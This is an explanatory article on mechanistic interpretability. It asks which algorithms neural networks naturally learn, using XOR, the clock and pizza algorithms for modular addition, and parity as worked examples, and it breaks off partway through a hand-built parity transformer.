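# Which Algorithms Neural Networks Naturally Learn

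## What "natural" means for an algorithm in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a collection of examples, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies how to get from the input to the answer, but the trained weights end up implementing some method, and for most tasks many other methods would have fit the examples equally well. Yet when researchers examine how trained networks work, they often find the same few methods, including some that no programmer would have thought of. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever makes a learner arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well.

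Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. Neel Nanda, who works on it at Google DeepMind, described its central hypothesis in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He said that networks have internal structure because they learn algorithms, and that "the algorithms that are most natural to express in the model's structure" make sense to humans. He called this a bold hypothesis, and it is hard to test as stated because "natural" could mean at least five things.

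### Networks, training and transformers

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. With one hidden layer it computes

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \, \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i) + c.$$

Here $x$ is the list of input numbers and $i$ indexes the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant $b_i$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. $N$ is the width of the layer, and stacking layers adds depth. Without $\sigma$, stacking would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

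Training starts from random weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and the gradient, found with calculus, tells us how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step against the gradient. Many training runs also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. This shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss towards zero and discourages solutions that need large weights.

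Current language models are transformers, which handle sequences. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts a running total, the residual stream, at that token's position. Each layer reads the running totals and adds something to them:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

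where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention part has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it.

The MLP works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position, and the dot product of a query with a key scores how relevant one position is to another. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head copies a weighted average of information from the other positions. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", whose meaning depends on whether attention puts its weight on "river"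 or "deposit". A final matrix turns the running total into logits, a score for each possible next token.

Each layer processes all positions at the same time, and the number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps. As Halverson notes, this provably prevents it from solving some inherently sequential problems. Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write intermediate tokens and read them back in, with each token adding another pass.

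### One function, two algorithms

A function specifies which output goes with each input. An algorithm is a series of steps for computing that output, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

Take exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1. Here are two MLPs that compute it, each with two ReLU neurons:

- the counting network, $\text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$
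- the difference network, $\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$

The counting network adds up the ones and makes a correction if there are two. The difference network checks for "$a$ without $b$" and for "$b$ without $a$".

| $a, b$ | Neurons of the counting network | Neurons of the difference network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
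| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give identical outputs whenever the inputs are bits. But for $a=2$, $b=0$, the counting network returns 0 while the difference network returns 2. The algorithm matters in practice, as well as the function, because it determines what the network does on inputs that the training data never covered.

### How to tell which algorithm a network runs

The most direct evidence is the weights. In a network this small, inspecting them is enough. Both neurons of the counting network weigh $a$ and $b$ alike, and both neurons of the difference network give them opposite signs. Something similar works for very simple transformers. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of a one-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs, and could rewrite its weights as tables of the form "if A came earlier and B is the current token, make C more likely". They had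 much less success with MLP layers, which is a serious gap because MLPs do a good part of the computation in real models.

Another approach, called ablation, is to remove a part and see what breaks. If we set the second neuron to zero, the counting network gets only the input 1, 1 wrong, and the difference network gets only 0, 1 wrong. In larger networks zero may be an unusual value for a part, so researchers also substitute an average, random noise or a value from a different run, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend running the test in both directions. Removing the suspected circuit (the subset of parts and connections that carries out the computation) should destroy the behaviour, and removing everything else should leave it mostly intact. They also recommend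 comparing the circuit with random sets of parts of the same size, because removing unrelated parts can easily break a network too.

The more pointed test is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines as overwriting some internal values with values saved from a run on a different input. Copying the first neuron's value from a run on 1, 0 into a run on 0, 1 leaves the counting network's output unchanged, because the count is one for both inputs. In the difference network, the same change raises the output to 2. Patching therefore tests a specific claim about what an internal value stands for. A weaker but very common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some piece of information off the internal values. Nanda objects in the interview that probes only show correlation, since the network may never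 use the information they find.

More than one algorithm can pass such a test on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly, then enumerated the possible explanations. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both got perfect scores on the patching test, each at several places in the network. Many different subnetworks also reproduced the behaviour exactly, and a single subnetwork could have several consistent interpretations.

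The counting network shows how this can happen. Its first neuron takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 on the four inputs. The neuron computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as "true", but if only 1 does, it already computes XOR and the other neuron just adjusts the output. Both readings fit all four inputs, so a claim about which algorithm a network runs is partly a claim about how one may decode its internal values. Passing one causal test is therefore weak evidence for such a claim, even with a perfect score. This problem is probably worse for tiny networks with yes-or-no variables than when the proposed algorithm predicts many separate numbers in the weights, because a wrong explanation then has more chances to fail.

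### Five senses of "natural"

An algorithm is *expressible* in a network if some setting of the weights computes it. This is the weakest sense, and the universal approximation theorem shows how weak. In the form that Halverson gives, it covers any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$ and any error $\epsilon > 0$. For each such pair there is an MLP with one hidden layer and output $\phi$ such that

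$$\sup_{x \in K} |f(x) - \phi(x)| < \epsilon.$$

The activation function must not be a polynomial. With $\sigma(z) = z^2$, for instance, every network of this shape computes a quadratic, however wide it is. For the S-shaped sigmoid, the idea of the proof is to build a curve from bumps. A neuron with a very large input weight becomes a step, and subtracting one step from another gives a bump. A row of bumps with the right heights can trace any curve.

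That algorithm is a lookup table, which stores an answer for each small region instead of working one out. The theorem gives neither the number of neurons needed nor a way to find the weights, and *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) adds that it gives no guarantee about inputs outside the training data. A similar theorem covers transformers, so if MLPs and transformers turn out to learn different methods for the same task, expressibility in this sense cannot be the reason.

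An algorithm is *compact* if it needs few layers, few neurons and small weights. Lookup tables are the standard example of an algorithm that a network can express but that isn't compact. A table with one neuron for every string of 30 bits needs about a billion neurons. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes more generally that the networks in the approximation theorem may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that any circuit of elementary operations compiles into a network whose depth, width and size follow from those of the circuit, so a short computation needs only a reasonably small network. The two XOR networks both have two neurons, but the squares of the weights and constants add up to 10 in the counting network and 6 in the difference network, so the difference network has a smaller penalty under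 weight decay.

Which computations are easy for a network depends on its architecture, and they are often not the ones that are easy for a programmer. A loop that updates a running state takes one line of code, but in a transformer each round of the loop may take up another layer. A single attention layer, however, already compares every position with every other. In 2022 Nanda advised people who wanted to guess at learned algorithms to imagine designing the weights themselves, and to expect parallel, vectorised linear algebra with few nonlinear steps. He also pointed them to RASP, a small programming language modelled on the transformer. His interview gives the example of a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A person would follow the game move by move and keep track of which discs are black or white. The transformer works out the whole board in parallel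 at every move, and Nanda found that it represents each disc as either the current player's colour or the opponent's. This is more useful than storing black and white, because the same network has to predict moves for both sides.

An algorithm is *learnable* if gradient descent from a random start reaches it with feasible data and time. Some algorithms are not learnable even though a very small network can compute them. One example is a function that outputs 1 for a single secret string of 40 bits and 0 for everything else. One neuron can compute it, with every input weight equal to 1 or −1. But a million random examples have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including the secret string. Without it, a network that always answers 0 fits the data perfectly, and gradient descent has no signal to guide it toward the string.

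An algorithm is *preferred* if training ends at it even though rival algorithms fit the training data just as well. This is inductive bias, and it goes beyond learnability because several of the rivals may be learnable too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, recognising an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. Classifying by shape would presumably have worked for most of the same photographs. Preference can also change during a single training run. Small networks trained on arithmetic often memorise their examples first and learn a general method much later, and the sudden late rise in test accuracy is called grokking.

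Finally, an algorithm is *universal* if it recurs across random seeds, architectures and related tasks. The best-documented example in language models is the induction head. Suppose the name "Neel Nanda" appears in a text, and "Neel" later appears again. A head in an earlier layer has copied to each position the identity of the previous token. A head in a later layer uses this to attend from the new "Neel" to the token that followed the old one, and raises the score of "Nanda". In his interview, Nanda reports seeing induction heads in basically every model he and his colleagues had looked at, up to 70 billion parameters. Still, an algorithm is only ever universal over some range of architectures. Elhage and colleagues found that, in their attention-only models, induction heads develop only when there are at least two attention layers, because the mechanism has to move information twice.

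Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks share an algorithm but may encode it differently, from strong universality, where their internal representations also match. They think recurring circuits across models support the weak version, but they consider the evidence for the strong version fragile. In 2023, Nanda bet that most algorithms would recur when the random seed changed, except for circuits that matter little to the network's performance. He did not claim to know what happens when a model becomes a hundred times larger.

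### Nanda's hypothesis in these terms

In these terms, Nanda's sentence claims that training ends at the algorithms that are easy for the architecture to implement, so the easy algorithms are also the preferred ones. It also claims that people can understand these algorithms. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) said the field's core hypothesis is that models learn human-comprehensible algorithms. That hypothesis restates the second claim but leaves out the reason for it.

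They could fail separately. Training might miss an algorithm that takes little compute, as with the secret string. Or it might learn a set of heuristics, rules that each give the right answer on only some of the inputs. A person could follow each rule and still not recognise the whole set as a method, and it is unclear whether that should count for or against the hypothesis.

The second claim also risks becoming impossible to refute. An algorithm that makes sense to humans need not be one that a human would have chosen, but if anything a researcher eventually decodes counts as making sense, every success confirms the hypothesis, and the failures rarely become well-known case studies. A fairer test is whether someone who knew the architecture and the task could have predicted the algorithm. Addition modulo a fixed number, the example Nanda said he was most confident about, is an awkward case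 by that standard. A person might use ordinary carrying, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, but the small transformer Nanda studied had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

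## Modular addition

Addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after dividing by $p$, so on a twelve-hour clock 10 plus 3 is 1. A network that learns this task takes two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and returns a logit for each of the $p$ possible answers. The numbers are given as unrelated tokens, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so the network has to learn any such structure from the answers. Since there are only $p^2$ pairs, researchers can train on part of the addition table and test on the rest.

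The task is popular because of an odd learning curve. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small, algorithmically generated datasets and found that test accuracy could rise from chance to perfect long after the networks had fitted their training examples. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before this happened. The standard example is a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo a prime. With $p=113$ there are 12,769 input pairs, of which *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses about 3,830 for training and holds out the other 8,939.

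In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such transformers compute and used the result to track the algorithm as it formed. They divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The general method develops gradually while test accuracy is still poor, and accuracy rises suddenly during cleanup. The follow-up, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), explains that this rise is delayed because the memorized answers add noise that interferes with the general method until training has removed enough of them.

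Grokking describes when a network generalizes, not which algorithm it learns. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which involves no neural network. We can therefore learn little about the algorithm from the learning curve alone, and have to look at the weights.

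### The clock

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers turn addition into rotation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues later named this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls it the trigonometric algorithm. The method has three steps.

First, the embedding places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point

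$$E_a = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right),$$

so that the point goes around the circle $k$ times as $a$ runs from 0 to $p$. Second, the network adds the two angles. It only has the cosines and sines, so it needs the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

Third, it compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate answer $c$, which gives a logit of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The network does all this for a few frequencies at once and adds up the logits:

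$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

Take $5+4$ modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With $k=1$, each step from one number to the next is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257 degrees, with coordinates $(-0.22, -0.97)$, and 4 sits at 206 degrees, with coordinates $(-0.90, -0.43)$. The identities give a cosine of $0.20 - 0.42 = -0.22$ and a sine of $0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97$ (allowing for rounding). That is the point at 103 degrees, which belongs to 2. The logits for all candidates, with different sets of frequencies, are:

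| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=1,2$ | $k=1,2,3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer, 2, but with a lead of only 0.38, because the neighbours 1 and 3 score nearly as high. The second frequency puts those neighbours far from 2 on its own circle, which raises the lead to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more for a large modulus. With $p=113$ and only the frequency $k=1$, the right answer leads its neighbours by about 0.0015.

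Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm by comparing the network's activations and weights with the periodic patterns it predicts, and by ablating particular frequencies.

The second step is the difficult one for a network because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which weighted sums cannot do. An attention head can approximate this multiplication because its attention weights depend on the input and multiply the information the head copies. Networks without working attention need another way to multiply.

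### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with $p=59$ and fixed the attention so that the head weighted every position equally. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but they could then only add or average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between the two points.

With $x = 2\pi ka/p$ and $y = 2\pi kb/p$, the sum-to-product rules are

$$\cos x + \cos y = 2\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\cos\frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad \sin x + \sin y = 2\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\sin\frac{x+y}{2}.$$

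Dividing by two gives the midpoint:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\; \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right).$$

The vector in brackets has length one and points at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. For $5+4$ modulo 7 with $k=1$, the midpoint lies at about 231 degrees, 0.90 from the centre. Doubling the unrounded angle gives about 463 degrees, or 103 after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of 2.

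To read off the answer, then, the network has to double an angle. Pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre, so it needs a function that treats a vector and its opposite alike. The absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute it, just as in the difference network for XOR. Since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every $t$, a few absolute values are enough for an approximate doubling. The resulting logit is

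$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints are spread across the inside of the circle and each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

Unlike the clock, the pizza works poorly when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because the factor is close to zero and the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. On a twelve-hour face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the signal can still be weak. For $5+2$ modulo 7, the factor is 0.22 at $k=1$ but 0.90 at $k=2$, so a second frequency compensates for the weak signal at the first.

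Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by reducing the embedding to one circle at a time. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% and the ordinary-attention network 100%. For isolated circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

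*The Clock and the Pizza* also introduces two summary measures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to the same small change in the embedding of $a$ or of $b$. It should be close to 100% for the pizza, which adds the embeddings, and it was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct logit depends mainly on $a-b$. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

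They then mixed the two settings using an attention rate $\alpha$, so that the head used $\alpha$ times its learned attention weights plus $1-\alpha$ times the constant ones. One-layer transformers of fixed width learned pizzas at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn clocks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than attention. This fits the idea that training finds whichever algorithm is easy for the architecture to implement, since the pizza needs only an absolute value while the clock needs multiplication.

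However, these results cover only networks whose embeddings form almost perfect circles. Just 34% of the one-layer transformers passed that filter, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks always learn the clock or the pizza, although some of the excluded networks may still have used periodic functions deeper inside.

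### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that if a modulus $n$ is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor, then the remainders after division by each of those numbers determine the remainder modulo $n$. In their example, $n = 91 = 7 \times 13$, and a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 that meets both conditions is 10.

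Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a divisor of the modulus $n$. A neuron can pick out a coset if the neuron's frequency divides $n$. At frequency 11 and modulus 66, the neuron's response repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder modulo 6. But most of the experiments use a prime modulus, which has no useful cosets because its only factors are 1 and itself.

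This is why McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets. At frequency 11 and modulus 67, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so numbers six apart get nearly the same response. For a frequency $f$ that shares no factor with $n$, let $d$ be the step for which $df$ leaves remainder 1 modulo $n$. An approximate coset around $c$ is then the set

$$\{c-k_1d,\,\dots,\,c-d,\;c,\;c+d,\,\dots,\,c+k_2d\},$$

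taken modulo $n$, for some limits $k_1$ and $k_2$. Here $d$ is 61, and going 61 forward around 67 numbers is the same as going 6 back.

They assume what they call simple neurons, whose input before the activation function is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ at the same frequency:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a-s_a)}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f(b-s_b)}{n}.$$

The shifts $s_a$ and $s_b$ set where each wave peaks, and the neuron's output weights form a third wave that peaks at $s_a+s_b$. McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer ReLU neuron of this type is active only on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Each frequency therefore narrows the candidates, and summing the logits selects the one that fits all the frequencies. This description applies whether the network computes the answer by multiplying or by taking absolute values.

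The simple-neuron assumption held up well. In MLPs with one to four layers, replacing the neurons with fitted waves still gave the right answer for every test pair over a large range of training settings. The first layer of transformers also fits the assumption, but their later layers contain waves in $a+b$ itself as well.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its depth and how it receives its inputs. A one-hot input represents a number as a list of $n$ entries, with a one in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn about $n/2$ frequencies. These are all the distinct ones, since frequency $n-k$ gives the same wave as $k$ up to a reflection. Adding another layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and it then grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

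Their Theorem 4.7 shows why a handful can be enough. It takes a network whose logits follow the clock formula with $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, so that the right answer gets a logit of $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n=113$, a success probability of $\rho=0.9$ and a margin of $\delta=0.1$, the condition is $m>(9.45+3.22)/(3.45-1)\approx 5.2$, so six random frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.6. A modulus ten times as large requires only about two more frequencies, whereas a network that used every frequency would need ten times as many.

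The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but it doesn't show that training will stop at that number. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why trainable embeddings or extra layers reduce the number of frequencies. The formula also leaves out the pizza algorithm's weakening factor, so real networks could need more.

The name "Chinese Remainder Theorem" is also questionable. The team first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. At $n=66$ they found a preference for frequencies that match exact cosets, but networks often learned only one of these, together with others that didn't match any. The networks do use the theorem's general strategy of combining several partial clues about the answer. This strategy yields testable predictions about the number of frequencies, but it is much looser than the theorem.

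### How training selects frequencies

One explanation for periodic weights is margin maximization. For weights of a fixed total size, the margin is the smallest amount, across all inputs, by which the right answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's. A network that already classifies everything correctly can still lower its loss by increasing these differences. If something also keeps the weights small, solutions with a large margin for their size have an advantage.

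*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), by Depen Morwani and colleagues, proves that in the largest-margin solution for a simplified network with one hidden layer, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency appears. The table for $5+4$ gives some intuition. For any mixture of the three waves, the logits of the six wrong answers add up to minus the logit of the right one. The highest wrong logit is therefore lowest when all six are equal, which happens when the three frequencies contribute equally.

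This matches the one-hot networks that learn $n/2$ frequencies, but not the transformers that learn only a few. The theorem also uses an unusual measure of weight size and requires at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, or 448 for $p=113$. More fundamentally, it identifies the best solution without showing that gradient descent reaches it.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how networks reach their solution during training. They trained one-hidden-layer networks with 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table for $p=23$, so there were no held-out pairs and no grokking. Every neuron still ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. If a neuron's input wave was shifted by a phase $\phi$, its output wave was shifted by $2\phi$.

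The doubled phase makes sense if the activation function squares its input, which is the case that He and colleagues analyse. With $x$ and $y$ as before, one neuron computes

$$\left[\cos(x+\phi)+\cos(y+\phi)\right]^2 = 2\cos^2\frac{x-y}{2}\,\left[1+\cos(x+y+2\phi)\right].$$

The wave on the right contains the sum $x+y$ with a phase of $2\phi$. An output wave with the same phase turns it into $\cos(x+y-z)$, where $z=2\pi kc/p$ is the angle of the candidate answer, plus terms that depend on $\phi$. Because $\phi$ differs between neurons, these terms cancel when the network adds up many neurons. He et al. compare this to majority voting.

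The factor $\cos^2((x-y)/2)$ is the square of the pizza's factor, and it affects the output even if the network uses all frequencies. Rewriting the square as a wave in $x-y$ and summing over all frequencies gives the true peak at $a+b$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$. For $5+4$ modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1. The network still gives the right answer, provided the logits are large enough.

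An experiment by He and colleagues connects this analysis to the ReLU networks. After training, they replaced ReLU with other activation functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4% with the identity or the cube. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (x+|x|)/2$, the networks apparently rely only on the absolute value, as the pizza algorithm does.

A neuron's starting weights are random and contain a little of every frequency. He et al. show that when these weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows almost independently of the others. A frequency grows faster if it is already large and if its output phase is close to twice its input phase. A small early lead therefore compounds until one frequency dominates the neuron. Since one-hot inputs give no frequency a systematic advantage, different neurons end up with different dominant frequencies.

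Other inputs do give some frequencies an advantage. In one experiment, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) represented the numbers modulo 20 with shifted copies of a pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three frequencies one at a time, strongest first. The preference for waves therefore seems fairly general, but which waves a network learns depends on the inputs and on chance.

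When He and colleagues held out a quarter of the table and used strong weight decay, grokking returned. Their networks first fitted only the training pairs and the same pairs with the numbers swapped. At that point each neuron held a mixture of frequencies. Its dominant frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the rest, and the test loss dropped sharply. This broadly matches the account of circuit formation and cleanup, but is more specific about what weight decay removes.

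Later work has strengthened the mathematical results and found an exception. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for every finite group, including groups of permutations. If a network with squared activations trains on the group's complete composition table, each neuron's weights approach a single component of the group's Fourier transform, with probability one over the random starting weights.

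A result this general cannot hold for ReLU. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) considers a single ReLU neuron without weight decay. The neuron starts out active on only one pair, where it lowers the logit of the right answer. Gradient descent reduces its activity until it is zero on every pair, which leaves no gradient to change it further. The frozen weights consist of one spike, which contains all frequencies in equal amounts. Nearby starting points lead to similar results, so this happens with positive probability.

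The single-neuron counterexample is weak evidence against the usual picture of wide networks, because one neuron could never have learned the whole addition table, and in the experiment with 512 ReLU neurons, each neuron did settle on a single frequency. The counterexample does show that the preference for single frequencies depends on the activation function as well as on the task and gradient descent.

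### When two networks run the same algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) continued the dispute over the clock and the pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examining the inputs to the first MLP layer for all neurons that share a frequency. If attention adds the angles, as in the clock, all input pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. If it averages the embeddings, as in the pizza, the pairs should fill a disc.

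They found a disc whether attention was constant or trainable. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side produced a torus instead, which keeps both angles separate. Adding coordinates turns the torus into the disc, so they regard all these networks as one family. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

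This is good evidence that ordinary attention does much less multiplying than the clock requires, but weaker evidence that the two attention settings are equivalent. The group's appendix compares the distributions of gradient symmetricity across hundreds of networks. The statistical distance between the two attention settings is 0.78, while the distance between the two kinds of MLP, which have clearly different geometry, is 1.35. Some neurons under trainable attention also respond to a wave in $a+b$, as expected from a partial clock. A mix of mostly pizza and some clock seems to fit these results best, and Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist.

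The disagreement over whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms may be partly about how abstractly to describe them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the trigonometric functions that implement Nanda's algorithm from its underlying concept, which is to represent numbers as rotations and compose them. The clock fits that concept directly, and the pizza fits it if averaging two points and doubling the angle counts as composing rotations. McCracken and colleagues draw a comparison to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph that is the same whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a queue or a linked list.

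Some disagreements can be resolved by specifying the level of description. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm when described in terms of approximate cosets, but not when described in terms of multiplications and absolute values. The choice of level matters because each supports different predictions. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, but it doesn't cover nearly opposite pairs. The pizza formula predicts the errors on those pairs when only one circle is left, so someone who wants to know where a network is fragile needs the lower level, even if the higher one is correct. Whether trainable attention produces a disc or a circle is an empirical question at any level.

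The choice of coordinates can also make similar algorithms look different. Earlier analyses of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used almost all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113, and finds that so many frequencies appear because the numbers are ordered by size. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of a single number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 is $3^4$ and 5 is $3^5$, so $4\times5$ is $3^9$. Exponents repeat every six steps, so this equals $3^3$, or 6. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead, the weights again show a few clean frequencies, and the network is doing modular addition on the exponents.

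A researcher may fail to find a known algorithm only because they used the wrong coordinates. But the freedom to choose coordinates also makes it easier to claim a match, as with the decoding choices for the XOR network. The discrete logarithm is fairly safe from this problem, because the structure of multiplication determines the new ordering before anyone looks at the weights. Approximate cosets are harder to judge, since McCracken and colleagues broadened the idea of a coset after the exact version failed to fit their networks.

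## Parity of a bit string

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. This is modular addition again, with a modulus of two and $n$ numbers to add. For $n=2$ it is XOR. A program can compute parity by keeping one bit of memory and flipping it at every 1. Transformers can learn addition modulo 113 from less than a third of the addition table, yet they struggle to learn the parity of 40 bits, even though there are transformers that compute it.

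### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, designed a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity for strings of any length. A special token stands at position 0, so a string of five bits takes up $n=6$ positions. Each position $i$ comes with the number $i/n$ and a sign that shows whether $i$ is even or odd. For the string 10110, which has $k=3$ ones, the network works as follows:

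1. An attention head gives every position the same weight. It can therefore compute the average number of ones, $k/n = 3/6$, and also $1/n$.
2. At each position, the MLP uses three ReLU neurons to compute

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(k-i) + \text{ReLU}(k-i+1)}{n}.$$

This is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else, so it puts a mark on position 3.

3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The difference between their averages is positive if the mark is on an odd position, which means that $k$ is odd.

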